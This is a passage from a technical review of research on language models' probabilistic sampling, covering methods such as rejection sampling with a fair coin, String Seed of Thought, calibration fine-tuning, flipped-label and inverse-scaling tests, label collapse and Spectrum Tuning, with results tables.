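4. If the answer is T, the candidate becomes a sample. If it is F, the software flips again.

The correct probability of accepting a candidate x is

A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x)),

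where P is the target, Q is the fair coin and M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). If p is 0.3, M is 1.4. The model should accept every 0 and accept a 1 with probability 0.3/0.7, or 43%. Out of 100 candidates, about 50 zeros and 21 ones survive, so 30% of the samples are ones.

The model still has to make a random choice here, which is the thing it does badly. However, an error in this choice has less effect on the result. If the model accepts ones 53% of the time instead of 43%, the share of ones in the sample rises from 30% to 34.6%, so an error of 10 points shrinks to less than 5. Xiao and colleagues prove that the method's worst-case error is below that of direct sampling as long as the model's error in accepting is less than

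1/max(p, 1 − p) − 1.

The proof assumes that the model makes no mistakes when it should accept with certainty. The limit is 0.43 for a 30% coin but only 0.05 for a 5% coin, so the guarantee is weak for rare outcomes.

The test covered 101 values of p on four models, with 100 samples for each value. On Llama-3.1-70B, the average gap between the stated and observed share of ones fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. Even a perfect sampler would have an average gap of about 3 points because of sampling noise. The gap shrank for all four models, in most cases by more than half.

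Simpler changes to the prompt were less reliable. For direct sampling from Llama-3.1-70B, the average gap was 25 points when the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, and 12 points with one wording that stated both probabilities. But the best wording differed between models, and asking for longer reasoning didn't consistently help.

The researchers also ran a version in which the candidate was always 1, to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the fair coin. The gap on Llama was then 12 points, so the prompt helped by itself. But this gain relied on a mistake, because the model usually left M out of its calculation. When the prompt told it to include M, the gap rose to 18 points. The full method, with the fair coin, had a gap of only 7 points even with that instruction, so most of its advantage comes from the algorithm.

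The method needs up to two candidates per sample on average, and each candidate requires a model call with written reasoning. Something outside the model must also supply the candidates, although submitting half the prompts with a 0 and half with a 1 would be enough. Most of the evidence comes from two-way choices. In a smaller test on the number of heads in up to five coin flips, the method still beat direct sampling, but its error grew with the number of flips.

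### String Seed of Thought

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, need no outside candidates. They prompt the model to write a random string and then manipulate it to choose an answer. The model works out how to do this itself. For a 50/30/20 target, it could add up the characters' numerical codes, take the last digit of the sum, and answer A for 0–4, B for 5–7 and C for 8–9. The codes in "k7Qz" are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365, so the answer is B.

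Adding up the codes of many characters evens out the biases in a model's strings. Suppose each character has a 70% chance of having an odd code, independently of the others. The sum of five codes is then odd 50.5% of the time. Misaki and Akiba prove more generally that the error shrinks with every added character, as long as most characters aren't too heavily biased. They also show that a more elaborate calculation, called hashing, can work when the characters depend on one another.

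The tests covered five models, with 100 calls per run and ten runs per target. The table shows the results for rock, paper and scissors with stated probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. The scores are Jensen–Shannon divergences multiplied by 1,000, and lower scores are better. Jensen–Shannon divergence is related to KL divergence but stays finite when an option never appears.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | String Seed of Thought |
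|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 117.3 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 113.1 | 9.8 |
| o4-mini-high | 115.5 | 17.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 108.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5 | 4.3 |
| Random number generator | 2.9 | – |

A model that always answered "scissors", the most likely option, would score 117.3. DeepSeek-V3 got that score in every run, which means it gave that answer 1,000 times out of 1,000. With the string method, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write long reasoning before answering, came close to a real random number generator.

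Another test with DeepSeek-R1 compared the string method with other methods on choices among 2 to 64 words. Paraphrasing the prompt and shuffling the options worked well for equal probabilities but less well for unequal ones. This fits the two causes described above, because shuffling can cancel a preference for a position but can't produce the unequal probabilities stated in the prompt. The string method did better than paraphrasing and shuffling, higher temperatures, examples drawn from the target distribution, and a list of previous answers.

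These results seem to conflict with an experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which models chose their own seed (starting number) for a random number algorithm and kept choosing the same few seeds. The reason may be that a repeated seed gives the same answer each time, whereas a long string rarely repeats exactly. Misaki and Akiba report a related failure in QwQ-32B, which sometimes used only part of its string, such as the first character, so any bias in that character carried over to the answer.

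The main drawback is the extra text, because the model has to write a string and do arithmetic for every answer. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong. Longer reasoning seems to be part of why the method works. When Misaki and Akiba made a 32-billion-parameter model reason for longer before giving random integers, the integers became more evenly spread.

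### Calibration fine-tuning

Both prompting methods leave the model's skewed default in place and compensate for it on every call. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) change the default by fine-tuning. Each of their 1,988 training prompts asks for one random number from a named distribution with stated parameters, and the model must reply with the number alone. The prompts cover 24 families of distributions. For each prompt, the researchers compile a finite list of possible answers and compute the correct probability of each.

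They compare two ways of training on these probabilities. Soft-target training shows the model the correct next-token probabilities at every step of an answer. Suppose the answers are "10", "12" and "20", with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each digit is a token. The first token should be "1" with probability 80% and "2" with probability 20%. After "1", the next digit should be "0" with probability 50/80, or 62.5%, and "2" with probability 37.5%. In general, the target for token v after the partial answer s is

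q(v | s) = (total probability of answers that begin with s followed by v) / (total probability of answers that begin with s).

The loss at each step is the forward KL divergence from these targets to the model's probabilities, KL(q‖π). The researchers draw each training answer from the target distribution and average this loss over its tokens, including the end-of-answer token.

Hard-target training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled from the target distribution, so the model has to learn the proportions from repeated samples. Spectrum Tuning also trains on sampled outcomes, but its prompts mostly contain examples instead of stated probabilities.

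The two losses have the same expected value apart from a constant that the model can't affect, so they have the same optimum, but they differ in how much the model learns from each example. The soft version used 189 training updates. The hard version used 1,988, with 16 fresh draws per prompt in each of two passes. Both used LoRA instead of changing all the weights. The median training time on four A100 GPUs was about 2 minutes for soft targets and 18 minutes for hard ones.

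The researchers trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families. They tested them on 12 families of distributions that were absent from training. Some were similar to the training families, while others were new in kind, such as a distribution with four peaks at stated locations. One was a choice among six outcomes with a stated probability for each, like the 50/30/20 example.

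For each test prompt, they drew 1,000 answers in separate calls. They measured error as the Wasserstein distance between the answers and the target, divided by the width of the target's central 90%. The error fell by a median factor of two to four. The two versions performed about equally well, and their results were statistically indistinguishable when they had the same number of updates. Ordinary fine-tuning on sampled answers was therefore enough to move the default, as the theory of cross-entropy loss predicts.

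The table gives the error on the new families and a general capability score (higher is better) for five of the models.

| Model | Error: original | Error: soft | Error: hard | Capability: original | Capability: soft | Capability: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
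| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Llama's very large original error comes from a few enormous numbers, not its typical answers. Extreme answers also roughly doubled the original error of GPT-OSS-20B. The trained models are still much less accurate than a true random number generator, which would have an error of about 0.01 with 1,000 draws from a normal distribution, roughly a tenth of the best errors in the table.

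String Seed of Thought improved some models but was unreliable, and it did worse than fine-tuning on every model the researchers tested it on. Most of these models are smaller than those in Misaki and Akiba's experiments, and many of the targets are harder to compute from a string. Changing the temperature didn't match fine-tuning either. Even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the original model beat both trained versions only for Qwen3-0.6B. Across four rewordings of the prompt, a trained model's worst result was better than the original model's best.

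### Effects on ordinary requests and on arithmetic

Baldelli and colleagues then tried 102 requests that state no probabilities, such as "Name a random city". With soft targets, the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of Qwen3-14B's probability rose from 3.5 to 536, and the share of distinct answers in 100 draws rose from 11% to 49%. Eight of the 12 models gave clearly more varied answers after either kind of training, but Qwen3-0.6B and both Llama models gave less varied ones.

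Answers can become more varied and still be far from the target distribution. When asked for a random day of the week, the original Qwen3-14B answered Wednesday 80% of the time. After training, its most common answer still came up about 40% of the time, compared with 14% under an equal split. Answers can also become more varied by becoming worse. On NoveltyBench, which scores answers on both variety and quality, eight models improved under both versions, but GPT-OSS-20B scored lower despite giving more distinct answers. One of its suggestions for the best car of 2023 was a "Honda Escape Hybrid Convertible", which doesn't exist.

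The researchers also asked for medical quiz questions with the correct answers spread evenly over positions A to D. Among usable questions, most models' answers came closer to an even spread, but soft-target training cut GPT-OSS-20B's share of usable questions from 100% to 21%.

The clearest loss was on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, where scores fell substantially. Most models also had a lower overall capability score after training, although some of the larger ones improved. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on numbers without reasoning teaches the models to answer too briefly. If so, mixing in examples with full reasoning might prevent some of the loss, but they didn't test this. The models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly suffered, which counts against the idea that training flattened all their probabilities.

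### Using a random number generator instead

One objection to this work is that it is unnecessary because a model can call a random number generator. Baldelli and colleagues agree that a generator is more accurate and uses less compute when someone has written down the distribution and needs exact draws.

Tool calls can still fail to give random samples. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, the models called the right function but didn't set a seed. The system that ran the code appeared to start from the same seed every time, so the answers repeated. Telling the models to take the seed from the current time helped, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always do so, and calls made at almost the same moment could still produce similar numbers. Gu and colleagues suggest a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls. A simpler solution, for a researcher who controls the software,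 is to sample outside the model. In the coat task, a program could pick the gender, ethnicity, height and colour for each description and put only those values in the prompt.

Baldelli and colleagues' main reply is that nobody can list some distributions in advance. A request for a random city, a story idea or a plausible customer complaint implies a range of suitable answers, but no table of probabilities exists to give to a generator. The model has to supply both the possible answers and their proportions, so its own sampling matters.

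This is a good reason to train the ability, but the evidence is weakest for requests that don't state a distribution, such as "Name a random city". Researchers can calculate the error when the prompt states the probabilities. Without them, they can count distinct answers and judge their quality, but they can't say how often Paris should come up. Fine-tuning on stated probabilities clearly improves sampling from other stated probabilities. Testing whether it also brings a model closer to the right proportions when the target is unstated requires a measured target, such as survey results.

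## Tests in which the prompt contradicts what the model learned

In a flipped-label test, every example in the prompt has the opposite of its usual label. A prompt might list 32 film reviews, with "negative" after each favourable one and "positive" after each unfavourable one, followed by a new favourable review for the model to label. A model that learned only from the prompt would answer "negative", while one that ignored the examples' labels would answer "positive".

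The target is close to 100% on the reversed label, so the model doesn't have to choose at random as it did in the coin and dice tests. The task is hard because the model's default is at the opposite extreme.

### Early results on model size

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran this test on five model families from OpenAI and Google. They used six two-way tasks, including film reviews, hate speech and duplicate questions, with 16 examples per label and 100 test items per task. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that reverses its answers scores below 50%.

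OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with ordinary examples and 22.5% when every example's label was flipped, so it gave the reversed label 77.5% of the time. PaLM, a family of Google base models with up to 540 billion parameters, scored as low as 31%. Small models' scores stayed fairly flat and often didn't drop below 50%. The researchers concluded that large models can override what they learned in pretraining and small ones can't.

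The evidence for a size threshold is weaker than this suggests. The GPT-3 models fell only to around 50%, although the largest has about 175 billion parameters. Wei, Wei and colleagues classed them all as small because they behaved like small models, which is nearly circular.

Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never scored below chance, even with every label flipped. But when the labels were unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM learned the mapping better than PaLM, by 9.6 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version. The tuned models could learn from examples, but they relied more than PaLM on a label's meaning when it had one. Instruction tuning doesn't always prevent a model from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 followed them and was also instruction-tuned.

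### Whether more examples remove the default

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the claims about both large and small models. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon, open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each task, they measured the predictions at every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the input, recording probabilities as well as answers.

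They first checked that the models used the labels at all, because Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that random labels barely hurt performance. With random labels, LLaMA-2-70B assigned lower probability to the correct answers on all nine tasks. The models also learned to tell which of two researchers had written a private message, a task that can't have been in their training data.

With flipped labels, accuracy rose well above guessing, and the smaller models changed their predictions too, but the models remained less certain than with ordinary labels. Kossen and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the labels are equally likely and zero when one label has all the probability. On film reviews at the longest prompt length, flipped labels raised entropy by 0.52 for LLaMA-2-7B, 0.39 for Falcon-40B and 0.17 for LLaMA-2-70B. For comparison, a model that puts 83%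 on one label has about 0.4 nats more entropy than a model that puts 99% on it. The curves had levelled off by that length, so the researchers concluded that more examples were unlikely to close the gap.

The two groups were partly answering different questions. Wei, Wei and colleagues used one prompt length and tested whether the model chose the reversed label more than half the time. Kossen and colleagues tested whether predictions of the reversed label eventually became as good as predictions of the ordinary one. A model that puts 83% probability on the reversed label passes the first test but fails the second. Even text-davinci-002 followed examples with reversed labels 77.5% of the time, compared with 90.3% for ordinary labels. The second test is more relevant to matching a distribution, because a model at 83% still gives the ordinary label in about one sample out of six.

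The plateau may occur because models discount older examples. When Kossen and colleagues showed models a run of ordinary examples and an equally long run of flipped ones, the predictions leaned toward the labels in whichever run came last. Gupta and colleagues found similar discounting in their coin-flip experiments. This discounting limits how much evidence a prompt can supply.

Suppose examples can supply odds of at most 20 to 1 for the label they show, and the model's default favours the usual label by 4 to 1. With ordinary labels, the odds multiply to 80 to 1, so the model can give the label shown in the examples up to 99% of the time. With flipped labels, the default counts against the examples and the odds fall to 5 to 1, or 83%. With arbitrary labels and no default, they stay at 20 to 1, or 95%. These numbers are invented, but Kossen and colleagues found the same order in how quickly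 models learned. Ordinary labels were fastest, then the arbitrary labels A and B, then flipped labels.

They also tried stating the reversal in words before the examples, for instance "negative means positive and positive means negative". On film reviews, this helped LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B when the prompt had few examples, but not when it had many. It had little effect on LLaMA-2-70B with any number of examples.

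Later work on much smaller models is also evidence against a size threshold. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. Some were transformers, which use attention to look back at every earlier token. Others were state-space models such as Mamba, which compress earlier text into a running summary, or hybrids of the two. All of them improved with flipped examples, and the transformers gained most as the number of examples grew.

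These gains may not show that the models learned the flipped labels, because Wang and colleagues measured them relative to the score with no examples. If a model labels 70% of items correctly by default, it scores only 30% against the flipped labels. Examples that only made it answer at random would raise that to 50%. This may partly explain why Mamba2 and the hybrid Zamba2 gained from flipped examples but barely gained from ordinary ones.

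### Symbol tuning

The "foo" and "bar" results suggested a way to make instruction-tuned models pay more attention to examples. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 datasets whose labels they had replaced with arbitrary numbers, words or character strings. The training prompts contained no instructions, so the model had to learn what each symbol meant from the 2 to 10 examples of each label. None of the training data had flipped labels.

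They then tested the models with flipped labels on tasks with two labels from outside the training set, using four examples per label. They scored answers against the flipped labels, so a higher score means the model followed those labels more often. Before symbol tuning, models of all three sizes scored far below random guessing.

| Model | Gain on flipped labels (points) | Ordinary labels with instructions: before | Ordinary labels with instructions: after |
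|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 26.5 | 63.9% | 57.6% |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 33.7 | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 34.0 | 82.2% | 84.4% |

The gains were large but raised the average only to about the level of guessing. The tuned models clearly followed the flipped labels on some datasets, so on others they still favoured the default labels or followed the two about equally often. On average they did at least as well as the original PaLM models, so the method roughly restored the ability that instruction tuning had removed. Wei, Hou and colleagues used a quarter as many examples per prompt as the earlier flipped-label study, and longer prompts might have raised the scores.

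The smallest model's gain came with a loss of about 6 points on ordinary tasks, possibly because it overfitted to the symbols. The larger models improved slightly on those tasks. A thousand training steps took 16 minutes on 64 of Google's TPU chips for the 8-billion-parameter model and 6 hours on 512 chips for the largest.

Symbol tuning changes how much weight the model gives to the examples in the prompt relative to its default behaviour. Unlike fine-tuning on a target distribution, it doesn't teach the model a particular set of answers, so the prompt still has to supply the mapping from inputs to answers.

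### An instruction against a familiar phrase

Flipped-label tests supply many examples of the unusual behaviour. In ordinary use, a person is more likely to state the request once. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report on a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and several of the winning tasks set an instruction against something the model had often seen in training:

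- Memo Trap asks for a changed ending to a well-known phrase. One prompt requests a quote ending in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to prefer "heavy" to "fonder".
- Redefine gives a symbol a new meaning. After a prompt sets π to 462, its first digit is 4.
- Resisting Correction asks for an exact copy of a sentence that contains an error, such as "prios" for "priors".

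Crowd workers agreed with the intended answer on every item they checked from these tasks. The models chose between two options, so guessing would score 50%.

On Memo Trap, models in nearly every family got steadily worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the smallest model in each family scored above chance, but the largest model in more than half of the families scored at or below chance. On Resisting Correction, scores also generally fell with size, although the largest models in some families partly recovered. The decline was steeper in two families that developers had fine-tuned to be helpful or follow instructions.

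McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to stronger defaults, since a larger model has learned common phrases and definitions more thoroughly. Wei, Wei and colleagues also expected larger models to have stronger defaults, but found that these models overrode their defaults more easily. The two results are compatible if size strengthens both the default and the ability to learn from examples. That ability can outweigh the default when the prompt contains 32 examples of the reversal, but a one-sentence instruction gives the model much less to learn from.

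Resisting Correction includes examples of ordinary sentences copied without change. A model that copies exactly and a model that corrects errors would both produce these copies, so the examples' likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the instruction is the only evidence that the model should keep the error. An example with a copied misspelling would be much stronger evidence.

Newer models can reason at length before they answer, which mostly helps on these tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) repeats the three tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini and varies how long the models reason. On Resisting Correction, all three models became more accurate with longer reasoning. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy when it began using extended reasoning and then held steady. On Redefine, Claude Sonnet 4 improved and the OpenAI models stayed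 about the same.

These results compare each model with itself at different reasoning lengths, so they don't isolate the effect of model size. One of the three models did better on Memo Trap without reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning reliably stops a model from repeating a learned phrase.

### When the label words have their own default

A model may also be more likely to output one label word than another, whatever it is labelling. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, study cases in which this bias is so strong that the model gives nearly every item the same label. They tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Two of them, Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, generate one token at a time. The other three, from the LLaDA family, are diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several passes.

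The label words varied, but the film reviews stayed the same. The table shows how often each model gave the first word of the pair after eight examples with alternating labels. The correct share is always 50%.

| Label words | LLaDA-Base | iLLaDA-Base | LLaDA-Instruct | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong / weak | 49% | 48% | 47% | 59% | 48% |
| positive / negative | 89% | 50% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
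| kind / cruel | 100% | 48% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

A model that answers "kind" every time is right on half of the items, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a model that guesses. The most extreme pair was "circle" and "square". With at least four examples in the prompt, the models collapsed toward "circle" in 170 of 172 settings.

The word a model initially favours often wins. Guo and Yuan measured the models' probabilities for the two words before showing any examples. In 33 of the 45 combinations of model and word pair that later collapsed, the initially more likely word won. It won in 24 of the 29 combinations where it had started out at least 2.7 times as likely as the other word, but in only 9 of the remaining 16, which is about chance.

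The prediction is much weaker with more options. In a test with four labels, the initially most likely word was the one the model collapsed to in 144 of 435 cases (33%), compared with 25% by chance. Word frequency doesn't explain the preference either. Where one word was clearly more common in general text, the model preferred it in only 7 of 14 cases.

The default also doesn't determine whether a collapse happens. Before any examples, iLLaDA-Base gave "positive" a probability of 70% and LLaDA-Base gave it 77%, but the examples corrected only iLLaDA-Base. Examples can also create a collapse in the direction opposite to the default. iLLaDA-Base initially favoured "safe" over "unsafe", at 61%, but answered "unsafe" every time in all 51 settings with at least four examples.

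The collapse on "positive" and "negative" is surprising because Falcon-7B and other models in Kossen and colleagues' experiments handled the same collection of film reviews well. Guo and Yuan used a single prompt format, and adding one space after "Answer:" changed the direction of the bias. The order of the examples also mattered. On "ancient" and "modern", three of the five models collapsed to "ancient" when the labels alternated, and all five collapsed to "modern" when the examples came in two groups. The results are good evidence that collapse happens across different designs, but they don't reliably show how common it is with other prompts.

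### How the default and the prompt combine inside a model

A collapsed model may have failed to learn the task from the examples, or it may have learned the task but have a bias toward one word that outweighs what it learned. Guo and Yuan tell these cases apart by looking at the log odds of the two labels for each item. Suppose the log odds of "positive" are +5 for a favourable review and +2 for an unfavourable one. The model answers "positive" both times, but the log odds are still higher for the favourable review. Subtracting the average, 3.5, gives +1.5 and −1.5, which makes both answers correct.

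This correction restored balance in all 45 collapsed cases, each with 200 test items, and good accuracy in 36. Restoring balance is nearly automatic, because subtracting the average tends to leave about half the values on each side of zero. The gain in accuracy shows that in most cases the information needed for the right answer was still present, but a constant preference hid it. In the other nine cases, the corrected log odds carried no useful information about the item.

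Subtracting the log odds that the model gave the same item without any examples repaired only 4 of the 45 cases. This should have worked much more often if the examples had left the default unchanged. The default therefore helps to predict the direction of a collapse but not its size, and the examples themselves add to the preference. The successful correction pushes the answers toward an equal split, so it would be wrong when the target distribution is uneven, such as a set of reviews that was 80% favourable.

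To find where in the model the preference arises, Guo and Yuan used the logit lens. A language model updates a vector at each layer and converts the final vector into a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the vectors from earlier layers. In Llama-3 and iLLaDA-Base, the scores of the two labels stayed nearly equal through most of the 32 layers and separated only in the last few. In LLaDA-Base, the scores of some label pairs were already far apart before the first layer, which suggests that the preference is built into the model's representation of the words.

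The logit lens only observes the model. Wang and colleagues intervened in it, using a method from Todd and colleagues that looks for the parts of a network that carry a task learned from examples. Each attention layer contains many heads, which are small units that move information between positions in the text. For a task such as naming a country's capital, the experiment works as follows:

1. Give the model prompts with ten correct examples and record each head's output at the last token. Average these outputs over many prompts to get one vector per head.
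2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows which capital belongs to which country.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much the score of the correct answer rises, and repeat this for every head.
4. Take the heads with the largest effects and add their average vectors to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples. If these heads carry the task, the model should now perform it.
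5. Run the model on a prompt with examples, but replace the outputs of these heads with averages taken over many different tasks. If the model needs the heads, its performance should fall.

Wang and colleagues also ran steps 4 and 5 on other, randomly chosen heads for comparison. On tasks that require a remembered fact, such as capitals and currencies, a small set of heads accounted for most of the effect, and adding their vectors clearly improved most models. In the hybrid models, these heads were mainly in the attention layers. Mamba2 hardly responded to the added vectors, so it may store the task in another way.

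For capitals, memory and prompt work together, because the examples indicate which remembered fact to retrieve. The method worked much less well on classification tasks such as sentiment and hate speech. The effective heads were more spread out and mostly different from those for factual tasks. Adding their vectors had inconsistent effects and lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance. Researchers use these kinds of task in flipped-label tests, so the results don't yet explain how a model comes to label a favourable review negative.

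## Comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning

In the flipped-label tests, Flan-PaLM relied more on the usual meanings of labels than its base model, PaLM, did. Comparing matched pairs like this helps to show where strong defaults come from. The two models share an architecture and pretraining data, so their differences come from later training, called post-training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on requests and good replies. Many developers then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply in a pair relative to the other. Some finish with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

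### Bringing out a skill and steering to a new distribution

Sorensen and colleagues separately tested the two uses of examples described earlier: capability elicitation, which brings out a skill the model already has, and in-context steerability.

Steering requires examples that contain information the model couldn't have had before. Suppose a prompt shows how one person rates the politeness of messages from 1 to 5. If that person gave a 5 to a friendly message full of swearing, the model should predict a high rating for the next such message, even if most people would object to it. It should also leave some probability on lower ratings, because one rating is weak evidence.

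The researchers built Spectrum Suite to measure steerability, using more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many tasks contain survey answers or ratings from one identified person. Others contain interchangeable texts such as haiku, random draws such as coin flips, or guesses people made under uncertainty. Each task has a short description and a series of outputs, and each output often has an input, such as the survey question.

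Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons between the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and raised it in 7. Each tuned model was given the best of three prompt formats. Two of the seven increases were on predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train assistants on. On eight general capability tests, which also came with examples, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

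According to Sorensen and colleagues, instruction tuning cut Gemma's accuracy at predicting one annotator's hate-speech ratings from 58% to 48%, and at predicting flips of a biased coin from 72% to 60%. But its accuracy rose from 73% to 86% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense with one right answer per question.

The probabilities changed more than the accuracy. The next table gives Gemma's loss and calibration error on five tasks. The researchers computed calibration error by sorting the model's answer probabilities into ten bands and averaging the gap in each band between the probability and the share of correct answers. "Spectrum" is a version they trained themselves, described below.

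| What the model predicts | Loss: base | Loss: tuned | Loss: Spectrum | Calibration error: base | Calibration error: tuned | Calibration error: Spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's World Values Survey answers | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 | 0.015 | 0.223 | 0.006 |
| A UK resident's view on a public issue | 2.50 | 10.5 | 2.47 | 0.069 | 0.239 | 0.116 |
| A person's guesses in a number game | 0.71 | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.029 | 0.163 | 0.015 |
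| A person's preferred chatbot reply | 1.62 | 4.94 | 1.43 | 0.041 | 0.194 | 0.020 |
| Choices in a simulated flight-booking task | 1.32 | 4.06 | 1.09 | 0.040 | 0.271 | 0.011 |

On the World Values Survey, instruction tuning lowered accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but it raised the loss from 1.50 to 4.10. A loss of 1.50 corresponds to a probability of 22% for the person's actual answer, and a loss of 4.10 corresponds to 1.7%. The tuned model picks the right option almost as often as the untuned model, but gives far too little probability to the other options.

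The effect of instruction tuning varies between model families. Loss on tasks with a limited set of answers rose in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it rose in 11 comparisons, fell in 3 and did not change significantly in 11.

### The Spectrum Tuning algorithm

Spectrum Tuning is supervised fine-tuning on sequences from the suite, starting from a base model. For each sequence, the procedure is as follows:

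1. Choose a task and shuffle its examples into a random order.
2. Write the description, then each input followed by its output and an end marker.
3. In 20% of cases, leave out the description. The first output then carries no loss, because the model has nothing to predict it from.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the outputs and their end markers, but not on the description or inputs.
5. Adjust the weights to lower this loss, and pass through the data only once.

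With a description z, inputs x and outputs y, the loss for a sequence of n examples is

L = −Σ log q(yₖ | z, x₁, y₁, …, xₖ₋₁, yₖ₋₁, xₖ), summed over k = 1 to n.

When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description and perhaps an input. One training task asks for random countries in Asia without repeats. If the list has 48 countries and is shuffled, each is equally likely to come first. A model that gives them equal probability has an average loss of ln 48, or 3.87 on the first output. A model that puts 90% on one country and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest averages 6.03. Training on the first output therefore favours a model that covers all the suitable answers in the right proportions.

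A model can lower its loss on later outputs by updating on earlier ones. Suppose half of all raters give friendly swearing a 5 nine times out of ten, and the other half do so one time in ten. The best prediction for the first rating is a 50% chance of a 5. As in the earlier two-coin example, one rating of 5 raises the probability of another from the same rater, here to 82%. A model that stays at 50% has an average loss of 0.69 on the second rating, while one that moves to 82% has a loss of 0.47. A model that jumps to 99% has a loss of 0.84, which is worse than not updating. Shuffling the examples adds to this effect because the model can't rely on their order. Leaving out some descriptions makes the model infer the task from the examples alone.

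The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the loss. When they trained on the first output alone, performance without examples stayed about the same, but with three examples and no description, the number of distinct valid answers in 100 attempts fell from 42 to 33. Training on the last output alone lowered the number from 37 to 17 when the model had only a description. Coverage therefore depends on training on the first output, and training on the later outputs helps the model learn from examples.

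### Results on held-out tasks

The test tasks came from data sources not used in training. On multiple-choice tasks, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in 3 cases, worsened in 2 and stayed the same in 10. On free text, it matched the base model in 28 comparisons, beat it in 4 and did worse in 1. Most of the steering benefit therefore comes from better probabilities, with little change in the most likely answer.

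Another test gave the models a description and a question but no examples, and compared their answer probabilities with a known distribution. The seven datasets included survey answers by country, film ratings and draws from an urn with stated numbers of coloured balls. Spectrum Tuning did better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in 1. On the country surveys, Gemma's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target was 0.094 for the base model, 0.270 after instruction tuning and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. On the urn draws, the figures were 0.071, 0.185 and 0.021.

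Instruction tuning increased the divergence in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on the urn task, where the divergence fell from 0.124 to 0.086.

These scores make the base models look better than they are, because the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers before comparing them. Base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, so a researcher who sampled from one would have to discard many of its replies. Spectrum Tuning raised this share to more than 90%.

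Models also had to both fit a distribution and give usable answers in 22 open-ended tasks that a program could check. Given only a description, the instruction-tuned models gave valid answers more than 70% of the time but kept repeating them. Base models gave valid answers less than 20% of the time. In 100 attempts, Spectrum-tuned Gemma produced an average of 40.5 distinct valid answers, compared with 6.2 for the better of the base and instruction-tuned versions.

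The main experiments used batches of 2,048 sequences, so one pass through the 38,800 training sequences took only about 19 weight updates. With batches of 512, and so more updates, the average number of distinct valid answers from a description rose from 36.7 to 44.8. The main results therefore probably understate what the method can do, at least for models of this size. The researchers didn't test models with more than 14 billion parameters.

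### The stages that narrow a model's answers

Jang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models on prompts that state the target probabilities. The average total variation distance from the targets was higher after instruction tuning, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning with no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so training on preferences isn't necessary for this increase.

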